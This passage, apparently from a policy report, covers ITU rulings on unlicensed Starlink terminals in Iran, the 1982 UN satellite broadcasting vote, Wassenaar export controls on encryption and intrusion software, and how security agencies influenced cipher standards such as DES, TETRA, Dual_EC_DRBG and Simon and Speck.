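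The weakness of the 2004 agreement was that it bound only the two sides. When China later planned a secure signal for its BeiDou system that overlapped with Galileo's, the Europeans had to negotiate separately, which took years.

### Starlink in Iran

Starlink is the satellite broadband network of the American company SpaceX. Iran has never licensed it, but residents use smuggled terminals to get around the government's internet shutdowns, which it has repeatedly imposed during protests. Norway registered the system's main frequencies with the ITU, and the filing names the United States as an associated administration. Iran took its complaint to the Radio Regulations Board in March 2023, and ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services* sets out what the Board decided at the ten meetings up to March 2026.

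Under Article 18 of the Radio Regulations, a transmitter needs a licence from the government of the country it is in. This applies to a Starlink dish, which transmits as well as receives. In 2019 ITU members divided responsibility for enforcement. The country where the illegal terminals are must do what it can to find and stop them. The government that filed for the satellites must limit their use to authorised terminals "to the extent practicable", and must cooperate as far as it can when another country reports a problem.

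Norway and the United States replied that SpaceX's contracts prohibit use in countries that have not authorised the service, that SpaceX had shut down the specific terminals Iran identified, and that checking the location of every terminal in the world was not feasible. De Selding reports in *US, Norway duck issue of illicit Starlink use in Iran* that they also told the ITU the Iranian government itself might be using the service.

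The Board rejected most of this, based on what SpaceX had already shown it could do. Users in Iran had received a warning message in English and Persian, so the system could evidently locate them. SpaceX had also switched off terminals in other countries based on their location. By November 2025, the Board could also cite more than 2,500 terminals that SpaceX had recently found and disabled in a single area.

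Norway and the United States had a stronger case on one point. No rule explicitly requires an operator to locate and disable terminals, and in July 2025 the Board itself called this an "implied requirement". Norway said it would not order SpaceX to do this without an explicit requirement. The United States argued that the Board was exceeding its mandate and that its decisions went beyond what the conferences had intended. Iran weakened its position by giving few details of its efforts to find the terminals, although the Board repeatedly asked for them.

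The Board also changed its position on who was responsible. In November 2025 it concluded that an associated administration has no obligations under the Regulations, which left only Norway responsible. Four months later it noted that the United States had itself registered other frequencies that support Starlink, and it addressed its demands to both governments.

After three years, the Board had found Norway in breach of its obligations, and the Bureau had published the case at Iran's request, over American and Norwegian objections. But the terminals were still working, and the Board had no power to suspend the system's frequencies.

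The matter now goes to the world radiocommunication conference that opens in Shanghai on 18 October 2027. Its agenda includes an item on limiting unauthorised ground terminals, and the Board will report on the difficulties it has met. Delegates could add the explicit duty that Norway says is missing, which would remove Norway's main legal argument. That would not make governments enforce the duty unless delegates also attached a consequence, such as suspending frequencies, and the countries that sponsor the largest constellations have the most to lose from that. The clearer wording would also give governments that restrict the internet a more effective tool against their own citizens, so some delegations have a reason to oppose it on principle.

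### The broadcasting vote of 1982

The principle behind Iran's demand, that a foreign satellite should serve a country only with its consent, is older than satellite internet. In the late 1960s engineers expected satellites to broadcast television straight into homes, beyond the reach of national censors and broadcasting monopolies. The ITU dealt with the radio side in 1971, when members agreed that designers of broadcasting satellites must use all available technical means to reduce the signal over other countries, unless those countries consented. In 1977 they adopted a plan for Europe, Africa, Asia and Oceania that gave each country its own orbital position and channels, with beams that mostly covered its own territory.

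The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which has worked by consensus since 1962, took up the question of whether a state needed permission to broadcast by satellite to viewers in another country. In 1972 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty that would have required prior consent and let a state act against broadcasts it considered illegal. That autumn the General Assembly voted 102 to 1, with the United States opposed, to have the committee draft principles. Canada and Sweden sought a compromise based on consultation and agreement between the countries concerned. The United States argued that a consent rule would give governments a veto over the free flow of information, and after ten years the committee had still not agreed on a text.

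A group of mostly developing countries then took a draft directly to the General Assembly, where a majority was enough. The Assembly adopted it on 10 December 1982 as Resolution 37/92, by 107 votes to 13, with 13 abstentions. Under the resolution, a state planning a television service for viewers abroad should notify the countries concerned, consult any that ask, and start the service only on the basis of agreements with them. The United States, Britain, West Germany and Japan voted against it, and Canada and Sweden abstained.

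The vote showed that a large majority of states favoured prior agreement, and developing countries could cite it afterwards. But General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and most of the countries with the satellites and the television industries had refused to support it. Luxembourg had voted no, and in December 1988 a company there launched Astra 1A to broadcast to households across western Europe. The following year European governments adopted rules that required them to let in one another's broadcasts, which was nearly the opposite of the UN principles.

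The space committee went back to consensus. The Assembly adopted its 1986 principles on observing the Earth from space and its 1992 principles on nuclear power sources without a vote. The broadcasting principles remain the only UN space principles that states adopted over formal opposition.

The ITU's narrower rule has had more practical effect. Since 2000, if a government objects to a planned television satellite's coverage and the two sides cannot agree, the government can have the Bureau remove its territory from the satellite's official service area. The operator then has no right to protected reception there, but the signal may still reach anyone with a dish.

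## What did export controls on encryption and hacking tools achieve?

Export controls concern what a government tries to keep in its territory, whereas the broadcasting disputes concerned what it could keep out. These controls do little good if a foreign supplier will make the same sale, so since the early Cold War allied governments have agreed on common lists of goods to control. Software was harder to control this way than tanks or machine tools because it can be copied at no cost and the same encryption program can protect both a bank and an army.

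### From COCOM to Wassenaar

COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, operated from 1950 without a treaty or charter. According to NTI, about 30 staff ran it from an annex of the US embassy in Paris. Its 17 members were the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Any member could veto a change to the export control lists. Members also had to clear sales of the most sensitive goods with one another, so one government could stop another's export.

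The end of the Cold War removed COCOM's target. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), COCOM's members agreed in November 1993 to close it, and did so on 31 March 1994 without a successor ready. Each country then kept applying the old lists on its own. Russia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia joined the talks in September 1995, so several of COCOM's former targets helped set up the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its lists took effect on 1 November 1996, two and a half years after COCOM closed.

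The wider membership came with weaker obligations. Members promised not to direct the arrangement against any state or group of states, and they gave up the power to stop each other's sales, so one member may approve a deal that another has refused. For items on the two "sensitive" parts of the dual-use list, a member that approves a sale another has refused within the past three years must notify the group within 60 days. The first government can then complain, but the goods may already have left.

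### How a list entry becomes a licence

A new Wassenaar entry applies to companies through national law. In the European Union that means a regulation that applies in every member state, and in the United States an amendment to the Commerce Department's control list. Officials also choose how strictly to license the item. They can require an application for each product and buyer, issue a general permit that any exporter may use, or exempt whole groups of customers. *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, a US guide for exporters, explains that the United States withdrew most licence exceptions from items on the group's "very sensitive" list.

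Countries differed widely in how they controlled encryption software. According to Digital Data Security Limited, a company that sells an encryption toolkit and opposed the controls, COCOM's General Software Note exempted mass-market and public-domain software. Wassenaar inherited this clause. Taylor (1998) spoke to the Australian official in charge and reported in *preliminary Wassenaar details from three countries* that Australia refused to apply the clause because defence officials thought its coverage of encryption was an oversight. Denmark did not control encryption exports at all.

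### The American push for access to keys

In the 1990s, US officials promoted key escrow in addition to export licensing. Under key escrow, someone other than the user holds a copy of the decryption key and gives it to the authorities on legal demand. Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau describe the campaign in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000). Both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that wanted freer exports, and Diffie was one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret.

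The first attempt, in 1993, was the Clipper system, an 80-bit encryption standard whose keys would be split among federal agencies. Hardly anyone adopted it. The Clinton administration then let companies export products with 56-bit keys fairly freely during 1997 and 1998 if they promised to develop "key recovery", which was much the same idea. But foreign customers who disliked key recovery could buy German or Swiss products without it, so the plan needed other governments to join in.

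The US administration first took its proposal to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 29 mostly rich countries that was drafting guidelines on encryption policy. *EU*, a report by the civil liberties group Statewatch, says Britain and France supported the proposal and that the members rejected it in Paris on 27 March 1997. The guidelines the OECD adopted say national policies "may allow lawful access" to keys or decrypted data, but that governments should not read this as advice for or against passing such laws.

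Privacy campaigners called this a defeat for Washington, and Stewart Baker, a member of the American delegation and former official of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, partly agreed. In a press report that Young (1997) reposted to a mailing list, he said the United States had probably done better at raising awareness than at getting an endorsement. The guidelines were not binding, so a country could still adopt key escrow at home, but it could not cite an international standard as a reason for its neighbours to do the same.

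### The December 1998 decision

Washington took both aims, tighter controls and special treatment for key recovery, to Wassenaar. On 3 December 1998 the 33 members rewrote the encryption entry. Until then the list had covered encryption of any strength unless an exemption applied. The new entry set thresholds, expressed as the length of the key in bits. DFAIT's *Notice to Exporters* (1998), from Canada's foreign ministry, and the extracts from the list in Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Wassenaar Arrangement 1998* give the same figures:

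| Product | Outside the controls | Under control |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric encryption (both sides share one secret key) | Up to 56 bits | Above 56 bits |
| Public-key systems such as RSA | Up to 512 bits | Above 512 bits |
| Elliptic-curve systems | Up to 112 bits | Above 112 bits |
| Mass-market hardware and software, symmetric | Up to 64 bits | Above 64 bits, for two years |
| Software in the public domain | Any length | None |
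| Digital signatures and authentication | Any length | None |

A mass-market product had to be sold openly to the public, in shops or by post, telephone or electronic order. Users had to be able to install it without much help from the supplier, and the encryption had to be hard for them to change. Software was in the public domain if its makers let people pass it on without restriction, even if they kept the copyright. Members also lifted controls on pay-television receivers, short-range cordless phones and equipment limited to banking.

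The decision relaxed controls on most products but tightened them on off-the-shelf software. The General Software Note had exempted such programs whatever their key length, but now those with keys above 64 bits needed a licence. The engineers who lead the IETF objected at once. In a statement reposted by Hettinga (1998) in *Harmful changes to Wassenaar Arrangement*, they said the new limits would leave the network weak and hurt smaller countries most.

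The US and German governments described the Wassenaar decision on encryption differently. The US Commerce Department's announcement, in USIS Washington File's *U.S. Praises Encryption Controls Decision* (1998), welcomed the end of "a significant loophole" for mass-market products. Five days later, the German economics ministry put out a release headed "Export Control for Encryption Technology Relaxed". According to the translation in Kuner's *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar* (1998), the release said that certain states had sought special treatment for key recovery products and had failed. Both accounts were accurate, because the United States got its limit on mass-market software but no government got key escrow.

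National discretion weakened the controls further. Canada told exporters that it would issue a general permit for mass-market software with keys of up to 128 bits, so programs well above the agreed limit would remain formally controlled but could be exported without an individual application. The United States did not add the December 1998 changes to its regulations until January 2000.

Under consensus, a single objection usually preserves a control. The 64-bit limit, however, would lapse after two years unless every member agreed to renew it, so Germany or any other member could end it by waiting and withholding its agreement. Members dropped the limit at the end of 2000. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002) adopted the change in June 2002 but kept a 30-day government review before the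 first export of a product.

### What a key length was worth

An attacker who knows the encryption method can try every key in turn. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so the time for a full search is 2 to the power of the key length, divided by the number of keys the machine can test each second.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used a purpose-built machine to break a message encrypted with DES, the US government's 56-bit standard. EFF reported that the machine tested more than 88 billion keys a second and had cost under $250,000. Rambus' *DES Key Search* puts the speed at more than 92 billion, with over 37,000 search units working at once. At a round 90 billion:

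| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all | Average time to find the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9.3 days | 4.6 days |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 6.5 years | 3.2 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years | 6 × 10¹⁹ years |

The machine found the key in 56 hours, after testing about a quarter of the possibilities. Six months later, it worked with nearly 100,000 ordinary computers to break another DES message in 22 hours and 15 minutes, testing 245 billion keys a second, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*.

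In December 1998 Wassenaar lifted controls on 56-bit encryption, which a small charity had already shown it could break. This was sensible for governments that wanted to read foreign traffic, but a business that relied on a 56-bit product had little protection from a rival with a quarter of a million dollars to spend. The 64-bit limit was much less safe than it looks in the table. A search takes 256 times as long as at 56 bits, so 256 copies of the charity's machine would finish in the same nine days. A large intelligence agency could have paid the $64 million they would cost at the original price, and in practice they would cost much less, since most of the first machine's budget went on design.

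The earlier limit of 40-bit keys had also become easy to break. In 1992 the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading encryption company, to give quick export approval to products with keys of that length. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of the time could break a message encrypted with such a key in about a month. In 1995 two independent groups broke one that had been set as a public challenge. One group took about eight days, according to Richard Clayton's record of such attempts. By 1998 the EFF machine could break a 40-bit key in an average of six seconds.

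If the computing speed that a given sum can buy doubles every two years, each extra bit of key length gives two more years of protection, and a 64-bit key in 2014 would be as weak as a 56-bit key was in 1998. Attackers found a 64-bit key sooner than that because they could add machines as well as wait for better ones. In 2002, volunteers using their own computers finished a search for a 64-bit key after testing 85% of the possibilities. More than 330,000 people took part over almost five years. Researchers factored a 512-bit number, the size of the limit for RSA, in August 1999, less than a year after the limit was set.

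Both attackers and changing demand undermined the 56-bit threshold. By the late 1990s buyers wanted 128-bit encryption, which took no more computing power to run. The threshold had separated ordinary products from unusually strong ones, but now nearly every product worth buying exceeded it. Officials can either raise such a number regularly or weaken it with exemptions, and Wassenaar mostly did the second. It kept the 56-bit threshold on its list for decades and relied on the mass-market exemption to limit its effect. Any limit on the computing power used to train an AI model would become outdated in a similar way.

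### Did the encryption controls slow anyone?

Diffie and Landau opposed the controls but judged that they had worked for forty of their fifty years. They attributed this to companies' commercial incentives. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Building a weaker version for export and a stronger one for home was expensive, and it showed foreign customers that they were getting the worse product. Companies therefore tended to ship weak encryption, or none, to everybody. Export rules thus had much the same effect as a law limiting encryption at home, which the United States did not have.

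Weak keys also helped intelligence agencies more than the search times suggest. An interception system must decide in a fraction of a second whether to keep a message. The 1998 machine took six seconds on average to find a 40-bit key, or about 14,000 messages a day, far too few for bulk interception. But few people encrypted at all, which helped the agencies because most traffic stayed readable and the encrypted remainder stood out.

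The controls also kept making people less safe after they were lifted. Web servers went on supporting the old "export-grade" encryption options long after anyone needed them. In 2015, fifteen years after the rules ended, researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that made modern browsers and servers fall back on the 512-bit keys of the 1990s.

However, strong encryption spread to anyone who looked for it. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free e-mail encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed, and it soon reached other countries. A grand jury investigated him but brought no charges. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface chosen for easy scanning, and the government did not try to stop the book from leaving the country. Throughout the 1990s, a determined foreign army or criminal group could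 get good encryption. The rules mostly kept it from customers who used whatever came with their software.

American controls on encryption exports restricted sales more through delay than through refusals. In the 1999 fiscal year, officials approved 1,517 applications for encryption exports, worth about $3.7 billion, and refused 20, worth $13 million. These figures understate the effect of the controls because companies rarely apply for licences they expect a government to refuse. Licences also took weeks or months and had to name the final customer, which made them useless to firms that sold through shops.

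US controls on encryption exports collapsed at home before Wassenaar gave them up. By 1999 a bill to free encryption exports had passed all five US House committees that had to consider it. A federal appeals court had ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who claimed a free-speech right to publish encryption code, though the court later withdrew its opinion for a rehearing that never took place. The controls were also hard to apply to open-source software, which had no single manufacturer to license. The US armed forces wanted to buy ordinary commercial products with good security. Revelations about ECHELON, an American-led interception network, persuaded European governments that their own companies needed protection from the United States. On 16 September 1999 Vice President Al Gore announced that key length would largely stop mattering for exports.

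European governments freed most encryption trade among themselves and with close partners in June 2000, and the United States did the same in July. American rules still required licences to sell certain products to many foreign governments, above all equipment for protecting large communications networks. Diffie and Landau point out that those networks are the main target of American communications intelligence. The United States had replaced a general barrier to strong encryption with a narrower one where it most valued access to communications. Its agencies also had other ways to gain access, including placing weaknesses in encryption standards.

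### The 2013 controls on "intrusion software"

During the Arab uprisings of 2011, protesters who entered the offices of Egypt's state security service found an offer for FinFisher, spyware from the British-German Gamma group. Journalists discovered that a French company, Amesys, had supplied internet surveillance equipment to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya. Companies had generally not needed a licence to sell either product. Britain and France proposed controls to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and in December 2013 all 41 members, including Russia, adopted two. One covered systems that monitor traffic across large internet networks. The other, which proved to be the problematic one, covered tools for hacking into individual devices.

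The definition of "intrusion software" covered software designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. The software also had to extract or alter data, or change how a program normally runs so that it carried out instructions from outside. The definition excluded debuggers, copy-protection software and some other common tools.

Members controlled the equipment and software used to create, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technical knowledge for developing it. They did not control intrusion software itself. If they had, a traveller with an infected phone might have become an unlicensed exporter. The entry accurately described the control panels that companies such as Gamma sell, from which police infect and search a target's phone.

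It also described much of the work of defending computers. Security researchers often show that a flaw is real by writing an exploit, a short program that uses the flaw to make a device run outside instructions. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks with tools that generate and deliver exploits. Under the "technology" entry, a researcher might need a licence before explaining a flaw in detail to a software maker in another country, while criminals who used the same flaw would not apply for one.

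### The American draft and the long repair

The EU added the entry to its control list at the end of 2014 with little resistance, but the US Commerce Department met a great deal when it published its draft on 20 May 2015. The draft would have required a licence for every destination except Canada and removed most of the usual exceptions. Officials also proposed a policy of refusing exports of tools that included zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker.

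Hundreds of comments came in over the next two months. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences to keep sharing research with its own staff and outside experts. Under American rules, explaining controlled technology to a foreign colleague inside the United States can count as an export, so even a conversation between two engineers in the same office could be restricted. Others warned that firms would stop paying foreign researchers who reported flaws. Some of these concerns were speculative, but that autumn HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo, where entrants win money for showing flaws that manufacturers then fix, because of the legal difficulty of moving the results out of Japan.

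Critics had a strong argument that the controls would burden researchers more than spyware companies. A spyware company has a few large government customers and can afford lawyers to apply for licences, whereas a researcher who finds a flaw needs to tell the maker within hours. Supporters replied that the United States had caused much of the trouble by drafting its rules so strictly, and the controls caused less dispute in Europe, which partly supports this view. But the "technology" entry was in the common text, so national drafting does not explain all of the trouble.

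The United States accepted in March 2016 that the members would have to renegotiate the text. This took until December 2017, because a consensus rule makes a mistake as hard to correct as it makes a good control to adopt. The new wording made three main changes:

- It replaced "operation" of and "communication with" intrusion software by "command and control", which fits a spyware operator better than an ordinary testing tool.
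- It exempted technology that people exchange to report a vulnerability to those who can fix it, or to respond to a security incident.
- It exempted software that only delivers updates authorised by the owner or operator of the system.

The Commerce Department published a new rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision. A licence exception, "Authorized Cybersecurity Exports", now lets companies and researchers send listed tools to most destinations without applying for a licence. The exception is narrower for government customers in countries of concern to the US government, and it excludes sales where the exporter has reason to know that the buyer will break into systems without authorisation.

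### What the hacking-tool controls changed

Export controls gave some governments legal power over spyware companies that they had previously lacked. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan spyware company whose leaked e-mails had exposed its customers the year before, and required it to seek approval for each sale outside the EU. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher, by then insolvent, with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. Both governments would have had a less straightforward case if spyware had not been on the control list.

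The spyware industry as a whole kept growing. Its best-known company, NSO Group, operates from Israel, which is not in Wassenaar but models its own control lists on Wassenaar's. The Israeli defence ministry had to approve exports of Pegasus, NSO's phone-hacking system, and it approved sales to governments that used Pegasus against journalists and opposition politicians. The control worked as designed, but a government may approve sales to buyers it considers friendly.

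In November 2021, two weeks after publishing its rule on intrusion software, the United States put NSO and another Israeli company, Candiru, on a trade blacklist that restricts their access to American technology. It did so under its own law, without needing any other Wassenaar member to agree.

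## How did security agencies shape encryption standards?

Export licences apply to products already designed, but security agencies could also act earlier, in the committees that choose encryption methods, because most manufacturers follow the standards. From the 1970s, the NSA and its European counterparts helped to write, weaken or hold back several encryption standards, and outsiders often learned the details only decades later.

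### DES and the standard that ISO abandoned

DES, the 56-bit cipher that the EFF's machine broke in 1998, began as an IBM design. IBM changed it on the NSA's advice before the US government adopted it in 1977, according to *The Data Encryption Standard* (1987), an appendix to a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. IBM shortened the key and altered the substitution tables that scramble the data. At the NSA's request, it also kept some of the design criteria secret.

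Critics suspected that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had hidden a weakness in the tables used by the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Staff of the US Senate's intelligence committee investigated and found no tampering, but cryptographers outside government could not check this. Around 1990, academic researchers discovered a new way to attack ciphers, and DES resisted it unusually well. The NSA had apparently strengthened the tables while favouring a key short enough for a well-funded attacker to find by trying every possible key.

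ISO started work on an international version of DES in 1980. Price (1988) recounts in *Standards for Data Security* that the responsible technical committee met in Washington in May 1986 and asked ISO's governing Council whether publication was wise. The Council abandoned the project when publication was imminent. NIST, the US government's standards agency, mentions only that ISO voted to approve DES that year. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier reconciles the two accounts in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, writing that ISO first approved the cipher and then decided not to standardise cryptography.

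In *Challenges in standardising cryptography*, Chris Mitchell, a British cryptographer who has worked on ISO standards for decades, attributes the reversal to pressure from the US government. The US had a plausible motive, because anyone with the skill can turn a published algorithm into software, which is hard to stop at a border.

When ISO and IEC set up SC 27, their joint subcommittee for information security, around 1990, they excluded encryption algorithms from its work. ISO instead offered a register in which algorithms could receive reference numbers. In the mailing-list post *Simon, Speck and ISO*, Gutmann (2014) dismissed the register as a way for ISO to appear to do something. Members lifted the exclusion in the early 2000s, and ISO withdrew the register in 2005 because it by then had a standard containing ciphers, according to OIDRef's *ISO/IEC 9979*.

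The decision did little to stop DES, which banks around the world already used. But for about fifteen years, no ISO committee could compare ciphers and recommend a stronger one.

### Phone and radio ciphers weakened for export

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) wrote the standards for Europe's digital phones and police radios. Its own committee of specialists designed the ciphers, which manufacturers received in confidence.

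The 1998 cipher GEA-1 protected GPRS, an early form of mobile internet access. In *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*, Beierle and colleagues (2021) found that its 64-bit key gives only about 40 bits of strength, which reduces an attacker's work by a factor of about 17 million. The weakness comes from how the cipher's components interact with the way it loads the key. The researchers tried a million random variants of the design, and none came close to being as weak, so they concluded that the designers had hidden the limit on purpose. They did not find the same flaw in its successor, GEA-2.

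In a reply quoted in XDA Developers' *Report insinuates that early mobile data networks were deliberately backdoored*, ETSI acknowledged that it had followed export rules that limited GEA-1's strength. The cipher's 40-bit strength fits this explanation. American officials had given quick export approval to ciphers of that strength, and French rules of the time let people use and import a cipher without authorisation if an attacker could find the key in 2⁴⁰ attempts.

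TETRA, ETSI's radio standard for police, emergency services and some armed forces, has a similar history. It also carries data for pipelines, railways and power grids. ETSI gave it several ciphers with 80-bit keys for different customers. TEA2 was for European emergency services, TEA3 was for emergency services elsewhere, and TEA1 was for commercial users and restricted exports.

*All cops are broadcasting* (2023), by Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels of the Dutch firm Midnight Blue, was the first independent analysis of the TETRA radio system. It showed that the cipher TEA1 reduces its 80-bit key to 32 bits before encrypting anything. Crypto Museum, which has published the source code, explains that the cipher feeds the key into a 32-bit store, which is too small to hold all 80 bits. At the speed of the EFF's 1998 DES-cracking machine, trying every 32-bit key would take about a twentieth of a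 second.

In a statement reproduced in *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios* (Schneier, 2023), ETSI denied that this was a backdoor. It said that national security agencies had helped to specify the standard and that export controls "determine the strength of the encryption". Schneier replied that this was the definition of a backdoor. Whether the word fits depends partly on what buyers knew. Customers can judge whether a cipher sold as 40-bit is strong enough, but buyers of TEA1 saw an 80-bit key.

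Some governments probably knew the encryption was weak. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) cites a leaked 2006 American diplomatic cable that described the encryption in Italian TETRA equipment for Iran as "less than 40-bits". Power grid operators had no such warning. In *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, the journalist Kim Zetter pointed out to an ETSI official that the operators could not switch to TEA2 either. The official answered that export rules, including Wassenaar's, constrained every cipher in the family.

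Secrecy kept the flaw in TEA1 from independent researchers for more than twenty years. ETSI introduced three new TETRA ciphers with 192-bit keys in 2022 and made them public in 2024, according to *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*.

### Dual_EC_DRBG: a flaw in a published standard

Encryption software needs random numbers to make its keys. Computers collect a little physical randomness and use an algorithm to generate a longer sequence of numbers from it. Anyone who can predict the algorithm's output can work out the keys.

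Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, generates random-looking numbers using two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. At each step it holds a secret number r. It calculates r × Q and releases most of the result as its output, then calculates r × P to get its next secret number. Someone who knows a number d for which P = d × Q can multiply the output by d to get r × P, and so predict everything that follows. Working out d from P and Q alone is infeasible, but whoever chose the points could have started with d and calculated P from it.

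*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces how the Dual EC random number generator reached ISO. In 2003 the ISO/IEC subcommittee SC 27 had a draft standard on random numbers that did not include Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 countries voting approved the draft. Only the United States objected to the whole document. It attached a 153-page replacement, based on an unfinished American standard, that included Dual EC and its two elliptic-curve points. ISO and IEC published a standard containing Dual EC in 2005, before the American bodies had finished theirs.

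Bernstein and colleagues call this a takeover of the process. The ballot does not show why other countries went along, and a less sinister explanation is possible. Standards committees depend on a small number of volunteers, as Mitchell complains, and the Americans arrived with a more developed text. The other members may not have known whose algorithm it was. *Where does Dual EC come from?*, a page on Project Bullrun's website about the affair, notes that none of the standards documents names an author.

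People working on the American standard had doubts early. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked a colleague in industry where Q came from. The colleague replied that Q was essentially the public key for some random private key, and that the NSA had rejected another way of generating it, which he was not allowed to discuss publicly. In 2005 Niels Ferguson, a cryptographer at Microsoft, reported the possible backdoor to the American committee. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way".

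Ferguson and a colleague, Dan Shumow, described the problem publicly in August 2007. Most cryptographers then considered Dual EC discredited, but NIST kept it, saying it had no evidence that anyone held the secret number. Dozens of commercial products included it, and RSA Security made it the default in a widely used library. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to do so.

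In September 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA had engineered the flaw, citing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency. The NSA had privately described getting the standard through the international group as "a challenge in finesse". That December, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27's *A Cautionary Note on the Use of ISO/IEC 18031:2011* (2013) warned users. NIST (2014) dropped the algorithm from its draft revision in April, and ISO/IEC (2014) removed it from the international standard with a correction in September.

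Outside reviewers had found and explained the danger six years before Snowden's disclosures, though Mitchell writes that the world realised it only because of Snowden. The standards bodies acted only on evidence of the proposer's intent, although it was already mathematically clear what a dishonest proposer could do. Their procedures also discouraged review. ISO charges for its standards, and Kelsey later conceded that public review of the American draft had been "not very public".

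### China's WAPI proposal

China fared much worse at ISO than the United States had with Dual EC. In October 2005 it submitted WAPI, a Chinese security system for wireless networks developed by the company IWNCOMM, to a fast-track ballot as an addition to the international wireless standard. The Chinese government had earlier planned to make foreign companies license WAPI but dropped the plan. WAPI competed with 802.11i, the Wi-Fi security specification that engineers at the US-based association IEEE had written.

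Voting closed on 7 March 2006. IT World Canada reported 8 votes for WAPI and 17 against, and 24 for 802.11i and 3 against. WAPI therefore fell far short of the two-thirds it needed.

Critics objected to WAPI's secrecy as well as to the system itself. It used an undisclosed algorithm, and its supporters would not give working devices to companies outside China. InformationWeek reported that some ISO members complained in their ballot comments that its development was relatively closed. Foreign manufacturers would have had to build in a cipher they could not examine when 802.11i was already on the market.

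Chinese officials blamed lobbying for WAPI's defeat. According to *ISO Says "No" to WAPI, China is Not Amused*, a blog post from the week after the vote, they accused IEEE of "dirty tricks" and said Intel, the American chipmaker, dominated the organization. ISO members did mention intense lobbying, and IEEE had circulated detailed arguments against WAPI. IEEE had a commercial interest in the result, but the complaint about WAPI's secret algorithm was still valid.

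The Chinese government said WAPI would stay in use in China whatever ISO decided, and in 2008 China's national standards body was still asking for a separate international standard. WAPI's cipher had more success after China published it in 2006, which allowed others to study it. In 2021, ISO and IEC added it to their block cipher standard under the name SM4.

### Simon and Speck: the NSA meets resistance

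Simon and Speck are two families of ciphers that the NSA designed for devices with very little computing power, such as radio tags. The agency published them in June 2013, the month of the first Snowden stories, and the United States proposed them to SC 27 in October 2014.

Ashur and Luykx note in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck* that ISO approval would have made it harder for a country to keep out products that used the NSA's ciphers, because of the status that world trade rules give international standards. The NSA said it sought approval because the US armed forces wanted to buy secure equipment on the open market.

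Tomer Ashur and Atul Luykx, cryptographers at KU Leuven in Belgium, took part in the committee and are strongly critical of the agency. In the first consultation, Russia supported the American proposal, and Germany and Norway opposed it. Two of the ciphers' designers became editors of the project, so they were responsible for answering objections to their own work. The two editors told the experts that the decision to include the ciphers had already been made.

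Three ballots of national bodies followed:

| Ballot | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| Later in 2017, with only the largest block size left | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

Only the second ballot reached the two-thirds majority that could be accepted in place of consensus at this stage. The same result would have failed at the next stage, where no more than a quarter of the votes may be negative. Another 26 countries abstained in the first ballot, and many national bodies lack the expertise to judge a cipher.

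The NSA's supporters had a reasonable technical case. Academic researchers had studied Simon and Speck for years without finding a practical attack. The ciphers are very simple, which leaves little room to hide anything. A cipher that only its designer could break would amount to a new kind of public-key encryption, and nobody has shown how to build one from operations this basic. The NSA attested that it knew of no technique that would let it or anyone else exploit the ciphers. Mitchell thought in 2016 that suspicion of the United States was the main obstacle.

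The opponents asked why the NSA had chosen its design. A block cipher repeats a scrambling step many times, and analysts judge its safety by how many of these rounds they can break. The security margin is the share of rounds they cannot break. In 2017 the designers released a rationale that put the margins at around 30%. Experts in the committee combined the document's figures and got lower margins for nearly every version, and no more than about 18% for any version of Speck. The designers then said readers had taken one of their estimates too literally, and they lowered it. They refused to say whether the agency knew of attacks that academics had not published.

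Trust in the NSA was the other issue. Schneier (2017), in *ISO Rejects NSA Encryption Algorithms*, quotes a Reuters report that more than a dozen of the experts feared the agency might be able to break the ciphers. They cited leaked budget documents requesting money to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems". Some also saw little need for the ciphers. Curtis Dukes, a former head of the NSA's defensive division, told Reuters that whether they were needed was a legitimate question (iTnews, *NSA backs down in encryption row*).

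In April 2018, SC 27's cryptography group met in Wuhan with 16 countries present. Eight voted to cancel the project, four voted to hold another ballot, and four abstained. The group explained that the designers had refused requests for more information, and that its decision was not a judgement on the ciphers' quality.

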